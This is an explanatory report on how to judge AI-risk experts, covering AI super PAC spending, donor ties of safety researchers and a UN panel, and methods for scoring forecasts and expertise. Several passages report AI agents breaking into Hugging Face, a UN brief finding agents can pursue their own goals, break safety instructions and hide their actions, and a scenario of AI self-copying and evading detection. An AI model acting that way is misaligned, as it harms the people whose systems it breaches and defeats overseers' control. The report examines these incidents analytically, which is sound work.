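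Since 2025, AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on American elections. Fortune reported that Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums), launched that August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the network, which opposes regulation it considers burdensome. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the firm's two founders each gave $12.5 million.

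On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favor safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Dario Amodei personally gave another $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also donated to the side that wants regulation, so some of Brockman's own staff funded the side opposing his.

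Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, puts the two networks' spending for and against him at $21.3 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, count $8.2 million from Leading the Future, which opposed him. If the two counts are comparable, his supporters outspent his opponents, but he still lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The spending probably also made him better known as an authority on AI.

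Leading the Future did badly after that. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November. White (2026) finds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

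A super PAC can influence who is treated as an expert indirectly, by helping to elect the politicians who choose witnesses and advisers. The results also give some reason to doubt Sacks's theory. If the industry couldn't win voters' support with sums like these, donors on the other side probably couldn't create distrust by spending money either. The comparison isn't exact, because the break-ins of summer 2026 had given voters their own reasons to worry.

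### Donors and the UN panel

Nafeez Ahmed's September 2026 investigation for Byline Times found that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had been assessing. The headline quotes the UN as acknowledging "conflicts", but that single word doesn't establish whether the UN meant ties it knew about and was managing, or ties that should have kept a member out of a discussion. The acknowledgment is not an admission that donors influenced the panel's findings.

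Moskovitz and Tallinn have each invested in Anthropic and funded safety research. A panel member with ties to such a donor might judge the company too leniently because he cares about the donor's investment, or overestimate the danger because he shares the donor's fears.

Four days before the article appeared, the panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes it. The panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A panel eager to protect OpenAI would be unlikely to have written this, so the brief is evidence against the suspicion that donors' shares made its members lenient. But a donor worried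 about AI would have welcomed the brief, so it is no evidence against the suspicion that such donors made the members too harsh. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about one was no reason to think AI would stay controllable.

### Tests for creation and support

Four questions could help readers tell whether funders created these experts or only supported them. Each is more useful for detecting some kinds of influence than others.

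| Question | Would it reveal opinions changed for money? | Would it reveal selection for conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Did people hold their views before they got the money? | Yes | No |
| Do funded people disagree with one another? | Partly | Yes |
| Do they change position after the funding ends? | Yes | No |
| Do researchers without such funding reach similar views? | Partly | Partly |

Several of the most prominent experts were worried about AI before safety donors paid them, so the money didn't give them their opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger years before Open Philanthropy existed. Stuart Russell warned about it in *The Independent* in 2014, with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Open Philanthropy gave his new center at Berkeley about $5.6 million in 2016. However, a donor who selects for conclusions would also choose people like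 these, so their early warnings don't count against the claim that donors selected experts for their views. Checking whether the worry came before the money also doesn't work for someone who first heard of AI catastrophe as a student in a donor's training program.

People with the same funders disagree, though more about remedies than about the danger. In 2023, RAND's head recommended licensing to Congress, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". CSET's spokeswoman said that some of its researchers emphasized AI's present harms as well as long-term risks. Open Philanthropy also funded the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and skeptics often cite the low probabilities that its superforecasters gave. A donor who wanted only alarming findings probably wouldn't have funded the tournament.

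Coefficient Giving could test whether it selects applicants for their conclusions. It could ask all applicants for a probability of AI catastrophe, hide the answers from the people who choose among them, and later compare the answers of accepted and rejected applicants. If the two groups gave similar answers, Coefficient Giving wouldn't be selecting for conclusions among its applicants. The test would still miss people who never applied because they assumed they would be unwelcome.

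When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many researchers lost promised grants for reasons that had nothing to do with their opinions. To study the effect of losing funding, someone could compare what these researchers wrote before and after the collapse with what similar people who kept their funding wrote over the same period. The comparison group is essential because ChatGPT came out in the same month and changed many people's minds.

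Researchers whom safety donors never funded have also become worried about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton earned his living from a university and Google, and began warning the public as he left the company. Many of the ordinary machine learning researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey were worried too, though some of them must have read work that donors paid for.

The claim that AI risk experts depend on funders for their status looks right for many staff of Washington think tanks and for Horizon's fellows, but wrong for Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, who were already eminent. Donors have selected people interested in catastrophe, which probably makes those they fund more worried than equally able researchers. Nobody has shown that donors selected people for believing catastrophe was likely, or that many people changed their opinions for the money.

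### Funding that lowers the danger

Every expert is paid by someone, which is a good answer to the dependence claim. If that claim were enough to discredit anyone, it would discredit most of science. But this doesn't answer the selection claim, because funders differ in how much they care about a conclusion and how much they control who gets the money.

Adding a donor with the opposite opinion only partly corrects the skew. Suppose a second donor joins the invented example and funds 50 of the 800 unworried researchers and 5 of the 200 worried ones. If nobody gets money from both donors, 55 of the 125 funded researchers are now worried, or 44 percent. That is closer to the true 20 percent than the earlier 71 percent, but it makes the field look about evenly divided. Officials would learn more from a fund that several donors pay into but don't control, and whose reviewers judge applicants'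 skill and methods without knowing their conclusions.

Long grants that a donor can't cancel also help. CSET says it has complete discretion over its research, and that may well be true, but a center that relies on one donor still has to think about the next grant. Governments could rely less on donors by hiring technical staff themselves, and Zwetsloot says he would prefer permanent staff to fellowships like Horizon's. In the meantime, Stretton's rule would keep fellows away from conflicts of interest but might leave some offices with only company lobbyists to explain AI.

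Disclosure is easier than any of these changes. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and he also led Anthropic's 2021 investment round. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it produces its ratings, but SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. It has issued three downgrades, so it doesn't appear to be simply lenient. Readers should still know about these ties before they decide how far to trust a good rating.

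Safety donors are also becoming harder to separate from the AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the companies' value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already "pretty leveraged into AI".

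Donors who give the profits away no longer gain personally, but the organizations that will receive the profits still have a financial interest in them. For example, Coefficient Giving has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If a regulator stopped the AI companies from training new models, such charities could lose money, and so could the researchers who had recommended stopping them. Donors could reduce this problem by selling the shares early and putting the money into a fund that holds no AI stock.

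A committee considering a funded candidate should therefore ask what would have happened to her if she had reached the opposite conclusion. If colleagues with the same funder reached it and kept their jobs, the committee has little reason to discount her opinion because of the money. If nobody at her organization has ever disagreed with her conclusion, the committee should also seek the opinion of an equally able person who does.

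## Checking predictions, and whether reputations change after failed ones

Anyone can check an AI risk expert's dated predictions once the date has passed, regardless of who pays the expert. Nobody can yet do this for catastrophe itself, but many people who warn of it or dismiss it have also predicted nearer things, such as what models will be able to do by a certain year. How those predictions turn out is some evidence of how well a person understands where AI is going. When one fails, it is also possible to see whether the public thinks less of the person who made it.

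### How to build and score a track record

A track record is a person's past dated claims, checked against what happened. It is only fair if the person compiling it can't pick the claims after seeing how they turned out. A fair check has five steps:

1. Collect the person's dated statements by a fixed rule, such as every forecast about AI in their books, testimony and interviews over ten years.
2. Keep the statements whose outcome someone could check, and note how many fail this condition.
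3. Write down a test for each remaining statement, then apply it.
4. Score the results.
5. Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue.

The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

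Suppose two commentators give probabilities for the same ten startling events, and only one of the events happens. One commentator, who makes bold predictions, gave that event a 90 percent chance, and newspapers now credit her with foreseeing it. The other serves as a baseline and gave every event a 10 percent chance, because about one in ten such events happened in the past.

| | Forecasts | Squared errors | Brier score |
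|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold commentator** | 90% for the event that happened and for three that didn't; 10% for the other six | 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| **Cautious commentator** | 30% for the event that happened and for one that didn't; 5% for the other eight | 0.49 + 0.09 + 8 × 0.0025 = 0.60 | 0.06 |
| **Baseline** | 10% for all ten | 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90 | 0.09 |

The bold commentator looks much better on the famous event alone. Over all ten questions, she would have done just as well by saying 50 percent every time. The cautious commentator thought the famous event unlikely but still beat that 50 percent baseline overall, though ten questions are too few to show that she has skill.

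Few public predictions come with a probability. A scorer can decide beforehand what probability to assign to phrases such as "almost certainly", or can mark each claim right or wrong. The second method is cruder because it penalizes confident and hesitant mistakes equally.

### Tetlock's study of expert forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that famous forecasters tend to be less accurate, spent almost twenty years on the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. It included 284 experts, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, and some 28,000 predictions, according to an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and experts divided ten points among them according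 to how likely they thought each one was (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration (whether things they called 10 percent likely happened about 10 percent of the time) and discrimination (whether they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't). On average they barely beat a strategy of giving each of three outcomes an equal probability. They did worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than formal statistical models. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own specialty made a difference.

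The experts still did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, who answered as unsophisticated forecasters, so this doesn't mean that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the test was hard on experts because the questions were difficult and the answers were already limited to plausible ones, so experts got no credit for knowing which outcomes were absurd.

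Gardner and Tetlock write that forecasters' accuracy depended on their style of thinking. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible, while "foxes" drew on many sources, doubted themselves more and forecast better. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) therefore overstates the role of fame when it calls it the one consistent difference between better and worse forecasters. The two findings are still compatible, because reporters prefer decisive guests, as a chapter summary by CXO Advisory notes, and so find more hedgehogs. Fame itself probably doesn't make anyone a worse forecaster.

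Tetlock also recorded what experts said when they were wrong. Many said that they had nearly been right, though hardly any of them excused a rival's failed forecast on the same grounds. Others said that they had only got the timing wrong, or that they had made "the right mistake", since it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, but the hedgehogs still didn't catch up. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

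He then compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes's rule. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory that gives an event a 20 percent chance, while the rival theory gives it 60 percent. If the event happens, her confidence in her theory should fall to 57 percent. When results surprised them, foxes moved about 59 percent of the required distance, which would put the expert in this example at 67 percent. Hedgehogs moved 19 percent, which would put her at 76 percent.

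### People who call one extreme event

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting a shock that almost everyone missed may be a sign of poor judgment, even though it makes the forecaster look exceptional. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting, then found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts that professionals had given to *The Wall Street Journal*.

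Extreme events are rare, so careful forecasters seldom predict them, while forecasters who overreact to every signal predict them often and will sometimes be right. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarizes this result as a warning about one-hit wonders. As an invented example, suppose there are 900 careful forecasters and 100 reckless ones, and that 2 percent of the careful ones and 30 percent of the reckless ones predict a crash that then happens. Of the 48 people who predicted it, 18 are careful and 30 are reckless, so reckless forecasters make up more than 60 percent of this group but only a tenth of all forecasters.

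Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, discusses a newspaper's data on quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. He reports that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Yet people saw the real sages as those whose contrarian forecasts had proved right once or twice, even though these forecasters were wrong more often than not.

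A correct call does not always count against a forecaster. If there had been signs of the crash that careful people could read, and 20 percent of those people had predicted it, 180 of the 210 correct callers would have been careful. Forecasters can also use the long history of interest rates to judge what is normal, and AI has a shorter history. Someone who predicted in 2021 that chatbots would succeed may have understood something or may have been expecting a revolution every year, and we can tell which only by checking that person's other forecasts.

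### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock later helped to test forecasts about human extinction more directly. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They gave probabilities, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports large disagreements and very little convergence. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI specialists.

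In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checks short-term forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are already known. Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules that nothing would change or that the trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it wasn't shown to beat the assumption that the trend would continue.

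On AI, however, the specialists did better. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
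| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This counts in the specialists' favor, but the four results all depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one success than to four. They also don't show whether faster AI progress is likely to kill anyone.

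The institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction. The most accurate quarter of the participants didn't lean toward either high or low estimates of the risk. A reader therefore can't use these accuracy scores to choose between 0.4 and 3 percent. The test was a weak test of knowledge about AI, though, because many of its questions were about unrelated matters such as the price of hydrogen. The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030.

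### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known failed prediction dates from 2016, years before he began to warn about catastrophe. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts that Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Yoshua Bengio and another leading researcher, Richard Sutton, were on stage and didn't object.

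Whether Hinton's statement was right depends on which part one tests. As advice about jobs, it was badly wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a shortage, with an average salary of $571,000 in 2025. A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than Hinton's.

As a forecast about reading images, the prediction missed its five-year date but came fairly close by the tenth year. In September 2026, researchers from Alibaba and several hospitals published a model that recognizes 146 conditions in abdominal CT scans. The Chinese news outlet The Paper (2026) reports that it outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients, although diagnosis in practice also relies on a patient's history and laboratory tests. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident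 even when they're wrong* describes another test that year, which used 200 cases and deducted points for confident mistakes. The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models scored 758. The radiologists stayed ahead because they were better at recognizing when they might be wrong, though on accuracy alone the best model was nearly level with them.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his recommendation. Hinton's expertise covered how well AI would read images, but hospitals' need for radiologists also depended on regulation, insurance and the rest of a radiologist's job, since diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. Hinton made roughly the same distinction when he admitted the mistake in 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports him saying that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and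 was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The experts Tetlock studied also said that only their timing was off. Hinton has a better case than most of them, because AI did get much better at reading medical images. But students who took his advice needed the timing to be right. The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

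### Two warners, two skeptics and two company leaders

The next table shows the same kind of check for two claims from each of six other commentators. People often quote these twelve claims, but they weren't collected by a fixed rule, so they can't show who is the best forecaster.

| | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Eliezer Yudkowsky**, warner | 2001: his small team would build AI that surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
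| | 2021: at least a 16% chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened |
| **Daniel Kokotajlo**, warner | 2021: AI assistants would come into their own in 2026 | Right |
| | 2021: AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | About three years too late; Meta's Cicero played at a strong human level in 2022 |
| **Gary Marcus**, skeptic | December 2022: GPT-4 would still make foolish errors and invent facts | Right |
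| | May 2022: in 2029, AI would still be unable to do five listed tasks | AI has done at least part of one |
| **Yann LeCun**, skeptic | January 2022: no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
| | January 2025: within five years, nobody sensible would build AI mainly on today's kind of language model | Due in 2030 |
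| **Elon Musk**, company leader | April 2019: Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong |
| | March 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | No agreed test |
| **Dario Amodei**, company leader | March 2025: AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for software as a whole; Amodei said it came true inside Anthropic |
| | May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years | Due in 2030 |

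Some of these people expected AI too soon and others too late, but none of their errors settles whether AI will cause extinction. Yudkowsky's forecast for the Olympiad was the best of those mentioned here. Taken as 16 percent, it has a Brier score of 0.71 (lower is better), compared with 0.84 for the tournament's experts and 0.95 for its superforecasters. Both groups made their forecasts later than he did and so had more information. All three scores are poor because everyone thought the result unlikely.

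Marcus's list shows why a test needs exact wording. One of his five tasks was to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. By late 2026 AI systems had done this for some very long proofs, but Marcus could say that "arbitrary" means any proof. He would also lose only if AI managed three of the five tasks. LeCun could similarly reply that answering a question about a table isn't the same as understanding tables. He may be right, but he would then have to name a different test, preferably before seeing how models do on it.

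Yudkowsky's record has been debated in public more thoroughly than anyone else's. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several of his dramatic predictions that failed or now look overconfident. In an essay he last updated around the age of 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In a 2008 debate, he pictured a small team in a basement, with little computing power, building an AI that rewrote itself and took over the world. AI has instead advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel concludes that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

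Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. In a later comment, he wrote that he should have explained how he chose them and that he had done little to defend his conclusion about deference. He still thought the examples showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

The researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who break new ground should be expected to have mixed records. He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly never made big claims, and that over a decade many others had moved toward Yudkowsky's position. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities. He seems right. Ngo's point is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but a government needs reliable numbers to decide whether to prepare for a 5 percent risk or a 99 percent risk. However,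 a hand-picked list of failures can't show how unreliable Yudkowsky's numbers are.

The break-ins of summer 2026 fit Yudkowsky's long-standing view that a capable AI would pursue its task by means nobody intended. They do little to support his near-certainty about extinction, because people who put that risk at 10 percent could have expected such incidents too. They also fit part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025. In its entry for January 2027, an AI can hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The real models broke in, but that doesn't show they could have kept copies running unnoticed. LeCun called the incidents preventable but hadn't ruled them out in advance, so they don't count for or against his record of predictions.

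Detailed scenarios call for caution even when parts of them come true. Tetlock asked experts to judge many detailed scenarios for whether Canada would break up. Each one seemed plausible once spelled out, and the probabilities experts gave added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. Foxes did worst, with a total of 2.09.

### Whether anyone's standing fell

Hinton's standing didn't visibly fall after his five-year deadline passed in 2021, and he won the Nobel Prize in 2024. O'Donnell and Jones's *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, published in *Fortune* in November 2026, uses his mistake to urge humility about forecasting jobs. Yet he still gets invitations, and the article's own photograph shows him talking to reporters in September after briefing senators on AI. Citation counts wouldn't be a good measure of whether his reputation changed, because they mostly reflect how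 useful his methods are.

Yudkowsky became far better known after Garfinkel's review, when he appeared on TIME's list and published a bestseller. Garfinkel thought in 2022 that newcomers to the field mostly didn't know about the failed predictions, and the wider audience that arrived in 2023 probably knew even less. LeCun was still giving interviews around the world in the autumn of 2026, and Amodei still ran Anthropic.

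These histories don't prove that failed predictions leave reputations unharmed. Hinton might have had even more influence if he had been right about radiologists, and the release of ChatGPT raised the profile of nearly everyone who talked about AI. Measuring the effect of a failed prediction requires comparing a person's standing afterward with what it would have been otherwise, and we can't do that from the histories of seven famous people.

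Studies of forecasting also don't settle whether reputations change after failed predictions. Tetlock's volunteers were anonymous, so their mistakes couldn't damage their reputations. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs, not with their later appointments. Denrell's account of the supposed sages comes closest, since it suggests that people remember a rare success better than a string of errors. Kokotajlo may have benefited from this. Admirers of *AI 2027* often point to his 2021 essay, which is fair evidence, but they would need to count his other forecasts as well.

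A researcher could test whether failed predictions damage reputations by finding pairs of commentators who had similar standing and made equally bold forecasts about outcomes that could easily have gone either way, such as whether a model would pass a given score by December. Some would be right and some wrong largely by luck. The researcher could then count each person's press quotations, committee invitations and citations for two years before and after the result. If the counts changed by about the same amount in both groups, the failed forecasts probably didn't affect reputations.

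### Why a failed prediction may cost so little

Vague wording protects many forecasters. Amodei said that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, so he won't strictly have been wrong if it eliminates none. Musk didn't say what would count as being smarter than a human. By late 2026, models beat every person at some tasks and did worse than ordinary specialists at others, so his supporters and critics can both claim to be right. Evidence can also be slow to come, even in disputes that seem testable. The Decoder notes that Sam Altman spent years warning of rapid job losses before suggesting that AI may have created jobs, and that research so far supports neither claim.

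People have time to forget a long-range forecast before it can be checked. A reporter who quotes a forecast for 2030 will probably be covering something else by then, and the forecaster will have made newer, more interesting predictions. Gardner and Tetlock observe that *The Economist*'s annual forecasts are widely read each December and then forgotten.

Loyal audiences can excuse a failed prediction, sometimes with good reason. Someone who follows Yudkowsky for his arguments needn't stop because he was wrong about nanotechnology at 20. But an audience that accepts every excuse gives a commentator no reason to become more accurate. According to CNN Money, Tetlock thought confident experts, media in search of ratings and an attentive public might be "locked in a symbiotic triangle". Each gets something from a bold forecast, even if it proves wrong.

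Many people's reputations also rest on achievements that a bad forecast doesn't affect. Hinton's mistaken forecast about hospitals doesn't make him less trustworthy on how neural networks learn. But the public tends to form a single opinion of a person, so fame for technical work protects their reputation when they are wrong about how soon a technology will change society.

Organizations don't always want to know how accurate their forecasts are. During the Second World War, the young statistician Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. According to Gardner and Tetlock, he was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes". A ministry may likewise want an eminent name behind its AI policy more than it wants a good forecast.

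Gardner and Tetlock propose keeping running tallies of forecasters' accuracy and having advocates on each side say beforehand what result would make them admit they were wrong. A committee could begin by asking a candidate for her worst prediction about AI and what she changed afterwards. Garfinkel gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, who had publicly been fairly dismissive of AI risk, came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had dismissed it.

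## What can stand in for a track record on events that have not happened

A committee that asks candidates about their past predictions will find that many have never made one that anyone can check. Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe itself. The committee then has to decide whether the respect a candidate enjoys among colleagues shows more than popularity. It does if three things are true:

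1. The people who confer status can recognize good work in some part of the subject where the results are in.
2. They judge separately, so their agreement isn't one opinion repeated.
3. People who are good at the tested part are also better than others at the part nobody can test yet.

If the first premise is false, people gain status for something else, such as confidence or long service. If the second is false, ten endorsements may provide little more evidence than one. If the third is false, a candidate may deserve her reputation, but for a skill other than the one the committee needs.

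Even if all three are partly true, status may still be weak evidence. Suppose the correlation between status and tested skill is 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and so is the correlation between tested and untested skill. If status is related to untested skill only through tested skill, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so status accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in untested skill. If both original correlations are 0.3, it accounts for less than 1 percent.

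### Whether experts recognize one another

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested the first premise at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology. They introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about the workshop's subject. The researchers measured each person's status as the average rating the others gave them. The participants then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

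People agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and people with more years of experience got higher ratings. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. After the discussion, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the workshops, and none of the six results was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the most accurate people is to test them.

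Status may still have some value. The six correlations average about 0.2 in favor of the higher-status people, and a modest relation could easily go undetected in groups of 13 to 25 people answering so few questions. Many raters also knew little about the people they were rating, since in some workshops most participants were strangers. The UN's reviewers, who had three-page CVs to work from, were in much the same position. A colleague who has read someone's work closely might judge better, though the results were no different in the workshops where most people knew one another.

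The workshops also suggest that a committee shouldn't rely on one eminent person. Accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop, and the group's average answer was then about as accurate as the best-regarded member's, or more accurate.

### Consistent judges who are wrong

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index ignores reputation and looks for skill in the judgments themselves. A person rates several cases, then rates the same cases again without being reminded of the first ratings. Someone who knows what to look for should give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case:

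index = variation between different cases ÷ variation between repeated ratings of the same case

In this invented example, three people each rate the danger of three AI systems twice, on a scale from 1 to 10. System 1 is in fact the safest and system 3 the most dangerous.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carla** | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 12.5 ÷ 0.33 = 37.5 |
| **Dev** | 2, 6 | 5, 3 | 8, 6 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
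| **Emil** | 8, 7 | 5, 5 | 2, 3 | 12.5 ÷ 0.33 = 37.5 |

Consistency is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Dev's low score is a good reason to doubt him, because he hardly agrees with himself. But Emil gets the same score as Carla even though he has the danger exactly backwards. A careful phrenologist like Gall, who measured the same skull the same way each time, would also have scored well.

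The index may also miss real experts. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that when a test can't separate experts from novices, either the experts aren't experts or the test is poor. Most people would blame the test here, since they have good reason to think that pilots understand weather better than geography students do. Nobody could be as sure that the test was at fault if it failed to separate supposed experts on AI catastrophe from novices.

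### Comparing people with one another

Three other methods use people's agreement with one another, or their beliefs about one another, in place of the missing outcome.

The simplest is to choose people whose decisions resemble everyone else's. Suppose a candidate answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, a colleague does so with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

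chance of agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the colleague is right 70 percent of the time, a candidate who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with him on 62 percent of questions, and one who is right 60 percent of the time will agree on 54 percent, so the better candidate agrees more often. But if the colleague is right only 40 percent of the time, the better candidate will agree on 44 percent and the worse one on 48 percent, so choosing the candidate who agrees more often means choosing the worse one.

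In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) used decisions with known outcomes to test whether people who decide similarly to others are more accurate. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.56 for radiologists looking for breast cancer, 0.83 for dermatologists, and 0.84 both for forecasters of world events and for people guessing which of two cities was larger. Good judges made similar decisions, while poor judges erred in many different ways. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the good judges.

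The method failed on "wicked" cases, where most people were wrong. It also needs people who are right more often than not and who make their mistakes independently. A committee could reasonably assume this for questions such as whether a new model will pass a certain test, but it has no basis for assuming it when the question is whether advanced AI would escape human control. If most candidates share a mistake, the method will screen out the few who have noticed it.

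Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will say. Suppose two teams estimate the chance that an AI model will escape a test environment next year, and the second team's median is 40 percent. A member of the first team who says 45 percent scores better than one who says 70, whether or not the model escapes. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and be honest, their best strategy is to make the most accurate estimate they can.

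In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) compared scoring forecasters on their agreement with a panel of superforecasters with scoring them on the outcome. In their experiment, 1,284 people forecast things such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Those who expected to be scored against the panel were about as accurate as those who expected to be scored against the outcome, though slightly worse on a second measure that took in the whole range of their forecasts. Both groups did better than people who expected no score.

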